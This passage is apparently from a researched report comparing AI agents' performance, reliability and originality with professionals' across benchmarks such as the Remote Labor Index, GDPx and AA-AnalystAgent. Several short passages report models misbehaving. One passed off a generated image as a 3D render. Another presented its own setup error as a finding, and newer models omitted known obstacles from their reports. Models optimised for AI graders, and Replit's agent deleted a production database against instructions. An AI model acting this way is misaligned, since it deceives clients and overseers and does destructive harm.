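In the first results, the agent Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5. The projects Manus completed successfully were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper projects.

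Three evaluators judged each piece of work, and the majority decided. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful judgement because nearly all the work failed. Two people who each passed 3% of the projects at random would agree about as often. The evaluators also spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each comparison, long enough to notice a missing video but perhaps not a flaw deep inside a 3D model.

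Many of the failures would have been obvious to a client. About 18% of the AI work had corrupt, empty or unusable files, 36% was incomplete, and 15% was inconsistent from one file to the next. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the brief called for eight minutes, and a house might look different from one view to the next. The most common fault was poor quality, which affected 46% of the work. The few successes were mostly in audio, image, writing and data retrieval tasks, such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment or designing a logo. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially in fields such as architecture and game development, where checking means looking around a building or playing the game.

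The index's makers published much higher automation rates in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. That figure covers only the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The revised 15.8% is consistent with 38 successes out of 240.

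The agents also had a better set-up than in 2025. Each could spend up to 24 hours on a project, using a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent, the critic, opened the finished files and compared them with the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety added this step because agents rarely checked their own output critically, and found that it improved the results. Part of the rise since 2025 therefore comes from giving models more help, although one of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 scored nearly twice as high as the other with the same kind of set-up.

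Fable 5 costs more to run, so it also had a larger budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. A buyer would pay for failed projects as well as successful ones. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. The real figure is lower because most projects finished under the limit, but someone would still have to identify the one project in six that was acceptable.

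The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's projects next to the human versions and judges that no client would accept any of the three as finished. In one project, the client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring looks far better than the other models' rings at first glance, but up close the prongs that hold the stone are crude and rounded.

The models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer. METR's time horizons rely on success falling as tasks take people longer, which does happen in software. Models can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still fail at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. A model with a 27-hour horizon on software tasks may therefore fail at a two-hour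 job in another field.

The index has no human success rate to compare with these, because it counts the original freelancer's work as a success and gives no results for a second freelancer with the same brief.

### When an AI judges the work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, an agent that opens both versions of a project and assesses whether a client would accept the model's. The researchers adjusted it on four earlier models until its pass rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then passed far too much work from two newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, 2.9 times the human figure, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times the human figure.

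GPT-5.5's version of the bathroom shows how this can happen. Its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures, so the agent made an attractive picture with an image generator and delivered that as the render. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see that the picture hadn't come from it. But operating professional software is one of the things current agents do worst, and an AI judge that struggles with it may never look at the file. The judge is likely to miss the same faults that the agent missed in its own work.

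The critic may have made the problem worse. The newer models had already revised their work until an AI approved it, which would tend to remove the faults an AI can detect and leave the others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else.

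AI judges are still useful for ranking models, and this one put them in nearly the same order as the human evaluators. They are also more accurate on narrower work. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. On whole projects, though, a developer who relied on an AI judge could believe a model was ready for clients when people would reject more than 90% of its work.

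### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave models tasks from his own job, and they failed every one. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he counts a task as complete only if he would want to use the result. One task was moving an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. An agent transferred part of the text but handled the footnotes badly.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on five kinds of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch scored the results against a rubric of what it expects from staff. In October, the best models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which each met 65% of the requirements on average.

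Hong and colleagues write that, despite the 65% score, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled any reader who trusted the report. Fixing such an error takes more work than correcting a sentence, because somebody has to suspect the set-up, find the fault and run the experiment again.

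The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart so full of information that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer with the same task made a clean, simple one.

Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that task and has removed it from the test. Removing it is reasonable if the aim is to find out what models still can't do, but it makes the average score a poor guide to progress. If Epoch drops each task that a model masters, the average could stay near 65% while models take over more of the work.

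Newer models have not met Epoch's standard either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met it. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so better overall ability had not been enough. But the standard is what Epoch expects from finished work, not the average score of employees working alone under test conditions. Some employees' first drafts presumably fall short of it too.

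### Professional projects with checkable results

Two other recent tests use long professional projects whose results can be checked against known answers or explicit criteria. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, released one of them, GDPx, in early November 2026. GDPx has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, chip design, biology and software engineering. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in both law and finance.

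In the finance work, according to the business website Under30CEO, the model works on a private equity deal in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. It must search roughly 2,000 files for the facts it needs, much as a junior associate would, and has eight hours by default.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had raised the best score to 19.3%, with Fable 5.2 second at 16.4%. Safety filters lowered some of the scores by blocking work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), so Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking without those three fields. Which ranking is fairer depends on whether the reader wants to compare how useful the models are or how capable they are. A laboratory that needs help with biology gets nothing from a model that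 refuses, but the refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the most advanced models to be most valuable, left out sectors such as government and real estate, and promotes the test mainly for its difficulty. A score of 12% therefore does not mean that AI can do 12% of professional work. The rankings compare models with one another and do not show how many of the tasks a lawyer or banker would finish in eight hours.

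The score of zero in law also depends on the marking, since GDPx gives no partial credit in law and finance by default. Other tests of the same professions give very different results. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes a test of agents on investment banking, corporate law and management consulting tasks that would take a person several hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led that test in September 2026 with 75.5%. Neither score alone is enough to judge whether a model can be trusted with a merger agreement.

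*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, covers far more occupations. More than 250 specialists helped build it, and many contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and about a tenth of the tasks are public. A program compares most results with a hidden reference. In many tasks, the work must also meet a basic condition to earn any credit. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool collide with something.

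In June 2026 the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. It completed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. A third of the public tasks rely mainly on software with a graphical interface, but agents tended to avoid that software and write improvised scripts instead.

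Scores have risen a good deal since then. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on Snorkel AI's November leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. It fully completed 45.9% of the 122 public tasks and averaged 77.4% with partial credit. These two figures imply that the tasks it failed earned about 58% of the available credit on average, so its work on a typical failed task was still partly correct.

OpenAI uses the partial-credit score in its own comparison. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Fable 5.2. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. If those nine were unusually hard or easy, the real gap could be noticeably different.

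Sun and colleagues use experts' finished work as the reference, but they don't compare the models with a new group of professionals under the same limits. A specialist who spent two weeks on a project might not finish it in the five hours that each agent had. She might also lose marks for a defensible choice that differs from the reference. A model's score of 46% therefore measures how much of this work it can complete, but doesn't show whether a typical professional would do better under the same conditions.

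### From code to finished software

Results from workplaces show a similar gap between producing parts and finishing the whole. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described the study in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

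A simple calculation shows how both figures could be true. Suppose that AI lets programmers write code 2.8 times as fast but leaves every other step unchanged. If writing code took a share *c* of the time needed for a release, the new time is

T = (1 − *c*) + *c*/2.8

as a fraction of the old. Releases rise by 30% when T is 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which makes *c* about 36%. In other words, the figures fit a world in which nearly two-thirds of the effort goes into deciding what to build, reviewing it, testing it and getting it to users. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra code may simply be unnecessary.

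Downloads also depend on demand. A program can work perfectly and still fail to attract users, and writing more programs does not create more demand. An employer who measured achievement by coding activity, which is easy to count, would greatly overestimate what users get from AI.

People can fix a model's work, but this takes time. When Upwork tested agents on simple jobs from its own marketplace, they completed between 4% and 68%, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*. Feedback from experts helped, but took much longer and never made the agents reliable on every job. Upwork sells human work, so it has an interest in showing that people are still needed, but it chose jobs that favoured the agents.

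### Does it matter whether the work can be checked?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do.

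Training gives some reason to expect such a gap, since reinforcement learning works best when success can be checked automatically. Epoch's finding that models do better at data analysis than at design fits this explanation. So does Mowshowitz's account of GPT-6.2 Astra, which he says solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

The other tests suggest that work isn't always easier for models when a program can check the result. Nearly all the work in Agents' Last Exam can be checked this way, and the best model still fails more than half of it. Many of the early successes on the Remote Labor Index were logos and sound effects, which a program can't easily mark as right or wrong. Checkable work can still be very hard if the worker has to find one fact among 2,000 files or use unfamiliar software, and a brief can be easier to meet when many answers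 are acceptable.

The tests also avoid the most open-ended work. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task because nobody could score it objectively, but would accept a request to reproduce an existing game. Reproducing a game still requires skill, but the model doesn't have to decide what the game should be.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, gave Fable 5.2 open-ended projects before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he describes asking it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. The model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six playable games at the first attempt. He also asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about upcoming public projects, and read the agendas of 201 local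 governments to write the first issues.

These are whole projects made from very short requests, so the best models clearly don't always need a detailed specification. But Mollick was easier to satisfy than most clients, because he had no existing design to match and was glad to be surprised. The real test of the newsletter is whether anyone pays for it. Mollick also still finds the model well behind people in important areas.

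Models' scores are rising fast, which is a reason to think they will soon finish whole projects. One of the sharpest rises is on the test of banking, consulting and legal work that Mercor introduced in *APEX-Agents* (2026).

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | What changed besides the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) | More time and software, and a critic |
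| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (January 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026) | A revised version of the test |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) | A revised set of public tasks |
| GDPx | 12% (1 November 2026) | 19.3% (26 November 2026) | No reported change |

The changes listed in the last column make the exact size of most of these gains uncertain. Developers may also have trained models on the public tasks or similar ones. Even so, results on four different tests all improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index is the most persuasive because people judge each project as a whole, so a model can't raise its score just by meeting more items on a list.

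Kapoor and his co-authors also expect rapid progress, so they could accept all of this. They disagree with the optimists about how soon better scores will change how people work, and Epoch's experience suggests that the effect could be uneven. Someone still has to read work that meets 80% of the requirements, find the faults and fix them, so an improvement from 65% to 80% may save an employer little labour. Once a model gets a task right often enough that nobody feels the need to check, as with Epoch's basic charts, most of that labour disappears at once.

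## Are models as reliable as people?

On some well-specified tasks, the best models now make far fewer mistakes than people. Claude Opus 5 completed Mercor's month-end closes perfectly 20 times out of 20, while licensed accountants averaged 37%. But an employer also needs to know whether a model will get the same task right again, whether rewording the request will make it fail, whether it will give any sign of being wrong, and how much damage a mistake could do. Models have improved less in some of these respects than in accuracy, and studies comparing models with people have hardly measured any of them in people.

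### The parts of reliability

Average accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed. Rabanser and colleagues, of Princeton University, measured four other properties in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Consistency is whether a model gets the same result each time it tries a task, and robustness is whether it copes with small changes. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, as they define it, is how often the model breaks rules and how much harm follows.

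The models worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Nearly half of its 50 original tasks contained errors, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. Each model rated its confidence after each task, and an AI judge looked for broken rules.

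Accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the study, shows how uneven a single model's scores can be. All the scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1.

| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
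| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The consistency score measures whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps, and uses similar amounts of time and money each time it attempts a task. For outcomes alone, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 0.83, which implies that the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in five to seven of the 26 tasks. A customer who asked for the same refund twice could get different answers.

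Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. But failing every time also counts as consistent, so some of the smaller models may be consistent because they repeatedly fail the same tasks.

Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many did worse on reworded requests, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". GPT-5.5 has a perfect score for rewordings on τ-bench, but that score is based on average accuracy before and after the rewording. A model could therefore start failing three tasks and still get a perfect score if it also started passing three others.

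A model is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, and GPT-5.5's stated confidence on τ-bench differed from its actual success rate by an average of 11 percentage points. But good calibration doesn't always help a user decide which results to check. A model that states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is the same for its failures as for its successes.

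Rabanser and colleagues therefore also pair every success with every failure and count how often the model was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-5.5 scored 72% on τ-bench. On GAIA, models have not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest are worse.

A summary score can hide how serious a model's mistakes are. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety on τ-bench, a score based on the frequency of violations multiplied by their severity. The model broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, and those violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. Across all the models, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

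Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Replit's AI assistant, for example, once deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic, and says evaluators should test whether a system can recover.

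Small tests can't rule out such disasters. Running τ-bench's 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, and even if none ended in disaster, the true rate could be about 2%. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

### Five attempts at the same question

Suppose that a model succeeds 90% of the time and that the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds for the next. A company could truthfully advertise that the model has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.1<sup>5</sup>), or that it has a 59% chance of succeeding all five times (0.9<sup>5</sup>).

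Real attempts are not independent in this way, because some questions are harder for a model than others. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured the effect with 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Each model tries every question five times. The company's *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) ranks models by the share of questions they get right on all five attempts, because somebody still has to check the answer if a model gets a question right only some of the time.

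Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 64% of its attempts right, with five attempts at each question. If every question were equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved 99% of the questions at least once and 11% all five times. The actual figures were 81% and 41%, so it got about a fifth of the questions wrong every time and had mixed results on about two-fifths. Claude Opus 5 had the same average but solved 54% of the questions all five times, which makes it more useful for analyst work.

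OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 50 of the 80 questions (62.5%) correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, that would require an accuracy of 91% per attempt. But no model on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* averages more than 71.3%. Astra's successes on the other 30 questions can therefore add at most 8.8 percentage points to its average, which means it got those questions right in fewer than one attempt in four. So most of its errors are repeated failures on the same questions.

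Failures cluster in coding tests too. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a tool for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, and three of the five failures were on one task that it never solved.

Retrying helps a great deal when there is a way to check the answer, such as an automatic test for some code. A user could then run Gemini until it succeeded and solve up to 81% of the questions instead of 64%. Without such a check, the user can take a majority vote. If each of five independent attempts has a 90% chance of being right, the majority will be right 99% of the time. But a majority of Astra's five attempts could be right on at most 76% of the questions, because voting can't correct an error that the model makes nearly every time.

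Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models and found that in 57% of them, the model settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and defended it to the end. If the wording of a document misleads a model once, it may well do so again. A different model might be a better check than another run of the same one, because different models make different mistakes. Kimi K3 misread specialist terms in 48% of its failures and Grok 4.5 in 23%, but Grok 4.5 more often overrode what was in the documents.

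This matters little when someone would review every answer anyway, but a great deal when an agent's output takes effect immediately. Princeton's *Key Findings* calls a 90% success rate unacceptable in the latter case if the failures in the other 10% are unpredictable.

### Twenty steps in a row

Small error rates also compound within a single task, as with the month-end closes. An agent that gets each of 20 independent steps right 99% of the time gets the whole job right 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>).

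Here too, the result depends on whether the errors cluster. If all the errors fell on the same 1% of jobs, the agent would complete the other 99% perfectly. Checking also helps. If the agent caught and fixed nine in ten of its errors before they did any harm, its effective accuracy per step would be 99.9% and it would complete 98% of jobs. But a check comes too late if the faulty step has already sent a payment or deleted a file.

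GPT-6.2 Astra's results in computer security show what an agent can do when it can recover from errors. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Half the runs took about 15 hours or more, which must have involved far more than 20 steps. Few of those steps had to succeed the first time, because a hacker who fails can usually try another way in and can easily tell when one works.

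An accounting mistake gives no such signal. A forecast that counts a loan twice still adds up, so the agent carries on. Twelve successes on one network are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons give another view of consistency. The headline figures are for 50% success, but few employers would hand over work on those odds. METR (2026) rearranges its success curve to give the task length *t* for any success rate *p*:

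*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β again sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, the bracket equals ¼, so a small β makes the 80% horizon much shorter than the 50% one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for several models that are now a few generations old.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
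| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by about 40%. The newer model may have improved faster at completing long tasks than at completing short ones reliably. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure, since the 95% confidence intervals for Opus 4.6 run from 5.3 to 60.6 hours at 50% success and from 27 to 170 minutes at 80%. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates over the longer term.

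An employer might prefer a 99% horizon. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 that far gives about 20 seconds, but this mainly shows that the curve is unreliable at its ends. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on a few broken tasks.

A model with a 50% success rate can still be consistent on individual tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could identify the first third in advance could safely hand those tasks over, but GPT-5.5's results on GAIA and τ-bench suggest that the model's own confidence only moderately predicts whether it will succeed.

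Because METR times only the people who succeed, a horizon doesn't show how often a skilled person would complete the same work.

### Invented facts and citations

Language models sometimes state things that are false, including sources that do not exist. Researchers call this hallucination, though they measure it in different ways. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and lets models decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right:

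wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Both models therefore usually decline or give a partial answer when they can't answer correctly. The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but it guessed far more often. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is about two-thirds of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly.

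Compared with Carbon, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per hundred questions. That makes it more useful only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone looking for ideas might accept the extra errors, but a pharmacist checking a dose would not.

The best models have improved quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that leading models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they were right slightly more often than they were wrong. The current version of the test is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

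A hallucination rate is of little use without a description of the test. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI published a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched the model and changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI also revised the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the models' performance. OpenAI's figures are comparable with Gemini 4 Argon's 4% only if OpenAI counted errors in the same way.

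In legal work, an invented citation can make an otherwise good brief worthless. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 has 120 legal tasks and gives no credit for work with a serious factual error, such as a case that does not exist, even if it meets every other requirement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passes these tasks more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. This is good evidence that Astra produces usable legal work more often, but it doesn't show how often either model invents citations, because a model can also fail by missing a fact or a requirement.

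Models can also mislead by leaving things out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A test of factual questions would not detect these omissions, but they matter to anyone who relies on a model's report to decide what to check.

### Same verdict, different criteria

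Two judges can agree for different reasons, and those reasons affect where each will make mistakes. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. They had six models, all now old, label 2,286 English-language news outlets as reliable or unreliable based on their homepages. The models agreed with NewsGuard, whose experts rate news sites, on 85–97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly labelled about a third of those unreliable.

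The models seem to have relied partly on what they had learned about an outlet in training. On a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address. A model that relies on reputation will do well until a respected outlet declines or a new outlet appears. The models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable outlets. Loru and colleagues think this probably reflects associations in the training data, such as extremist language appearing alongside misinformation, rather than a political preference.

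In a second experiment, 50 Italian adults with no special expertise followed the same procedure as agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both groups chose and ranked five of six criteria, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and judged whether the outlet was reliable. On the 27 outlets that both groups assessed, people's verdicts matched NewsGuard's ratings little more often than chance. The agents identified every unreliable outlet but struggled to recognize reliable ones. They rejected 77% of the outlets that people had called reliable, so the two groups agreed mainly about unreliable ones.

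The agents and ordinary people both put factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave more weight to whether an outlet discloses its owners, as professional fact-checkers do, while people paid more attention to emotional language and good writing. The agents' criteria were not obviously worse than people's.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus draw a stronger conclusion from this study, which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. They argue that people often withheld judgement when the evidence was mixed, while models gave confident verdicts. That would be an important difference in reliability, but the published experiment supports it only weakly, because both people and agents had to choose between "reliable" and "unreliable". Gemini 4 Argon's results on factual questions also show that a model can learn to decline to answer, although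 declining to name a date is easier than recognising that the evidence about a newspaper is mixed.

### How human error compares

Professionals make many mistakes on hard tests. The emergency physicians in Brodeur and colleagues' study missed the diagnosis for nearly half of the patients at the first stage. According to Artificial Analysis, specialists with doctorates answer 65% of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, and skilled non-specialists answer 34% correctly, even with web access. These tests are deliberately difficult or limit what people can do, so they overstate how often professionals are wrong at work.

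Human consistency is harder to compare, because none of these studies had the same person attempt the same task five times. A person would also remember the first attempt, while a model can start afresh. The closest evidence comes from experts judging other people's work. The software maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and GDPval's graders disagreed with each other nearly as often. So a model that reaches different conclusions on different days is not unusual by human standards, at least when the work requires judgement.

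In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and their colleagues Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen argue that hallucination doesn't rule out general intelligence in language models, because people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. They also argue that hallucination is becoming less common. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and its commenters report both arguments.

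Readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, objected that models make completely different kinds of mistakes from people. They also argued that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her answers might be weak, and would probably be right, whereas a model's errors are "completely unpredictable".

The evidence contradicts the strongest version of the second objection. GPT-5.5 was more confident about its successes than its failures in 72% of comparisons on τ-bench, and Gemini 4 Argon rarely gives a wrong answer to a question it can't answer correctly. Outsiders can also predict some errors, because the models show a pattern of bias in how they treat right-leaning outlets. People have a similar bias. Loru and colleagues cite an analysis of 67 studies, with more than 195,000 participants, which found that people tend to reject true information more than they believe falsehoods.

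A weaker version of the objection still holds. On GAIA's open-ended tasks, newer models are no better at identifying their own failures, so a user can't assume that a confident report is complete. But the professor's self-knowledge is plausible rather than proven, because nobody has given professionals the same tasks and asked how confident they are. Forecasting is the closest thing to such a test, since people and models both state probabilities. The best bots tied with Metaculus's professional forecasters, but the full field of bots clearly lost to them. This suggests that the best models can express uncertainty about as well as experts in at least one field, but that a typical model can't.

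The objection that models make different kinds of mistakes from people is also partly right. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch AI but got a basic setting wrong and reported the resulting failures as a discovery. A manager who saw how well it did the rest of the job might not think to check the settings. Competence at the hard parts of a job is usually a better guide to competence at the easy parts in people than in models.

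Firms also guard against human error by having a second person check the work. This helps because two accountants are unlikely to misread a document in the same way. Two copies of one model are much more likely to do so, as the repeated failures on AA-AnalystAgent show. If thousands of firms use the same model, they may all make the same mistake, even if each makes fewer errors than before.

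## Are their ideas and creative works original?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In 1950 Alan Turing named this "Lady Lovelace's Objection" and considered a version of it, that a machine can never do anything really new. He answered that machines often surprised him, and that a person's original work might also come from what they had been taught.

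Lovelace's reason applies better to Babbage's engine than to a language model. Nobody orders a model to write a particular line of verse, and its developers can't predict which line it will write. People who make the objection today usually argue instead that a model can only rearrange the human writing it was trained on. But human writers also learn from other people's work, and some rearrangements are new, so we still have to look at what models produce to judge whether it is original.

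Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in history. The first standard is easier for people to meet, but it is hard to check whether a model has met it, because the idea may be somewhere in training data that outsiders can't search. Historical novelty is easier to establish in fields that keep good records. Mathematicians can usually tell whether a theorem already had a proof, and models have now found new proofs, but there is no comparable record of plots and metaphors.

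Unlike either kind of novelty, variety is a property of a set of outputs rather than a single one. A model could invent an excellent story that nobody has told before and then give that same story to everyone who asks for one.

### Scoring a list of words

Psychologists call the ability to produce many different ideas divergent thinking. In the Alternative Uses Task, people suggest new uses for an ordinary object such as a brick, and judges rate the suggestions. In the Divergent Association Task, people list ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. This test is quicker to mark because a computer calculates the score.

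The computer represents each word as a long list of numbers, which it derives from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. These numbers act like an arrow pointing in some direction. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is

100 × (1 − average similarity of all pairs)

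This example uses only three words and invented similarities. In the list "cat, dog, treaty", the similarity is 0.80 between cat and dog, 0.10 between cat and treaty, and 0.12 between dog and treaty. The average is 0.34, so the list scores 66. Replacing "dog" with "glacier", which has a similarity of 0.15 to cat and 0.08 to treaty, lowers the average to 0.11 and raises the score to 89.

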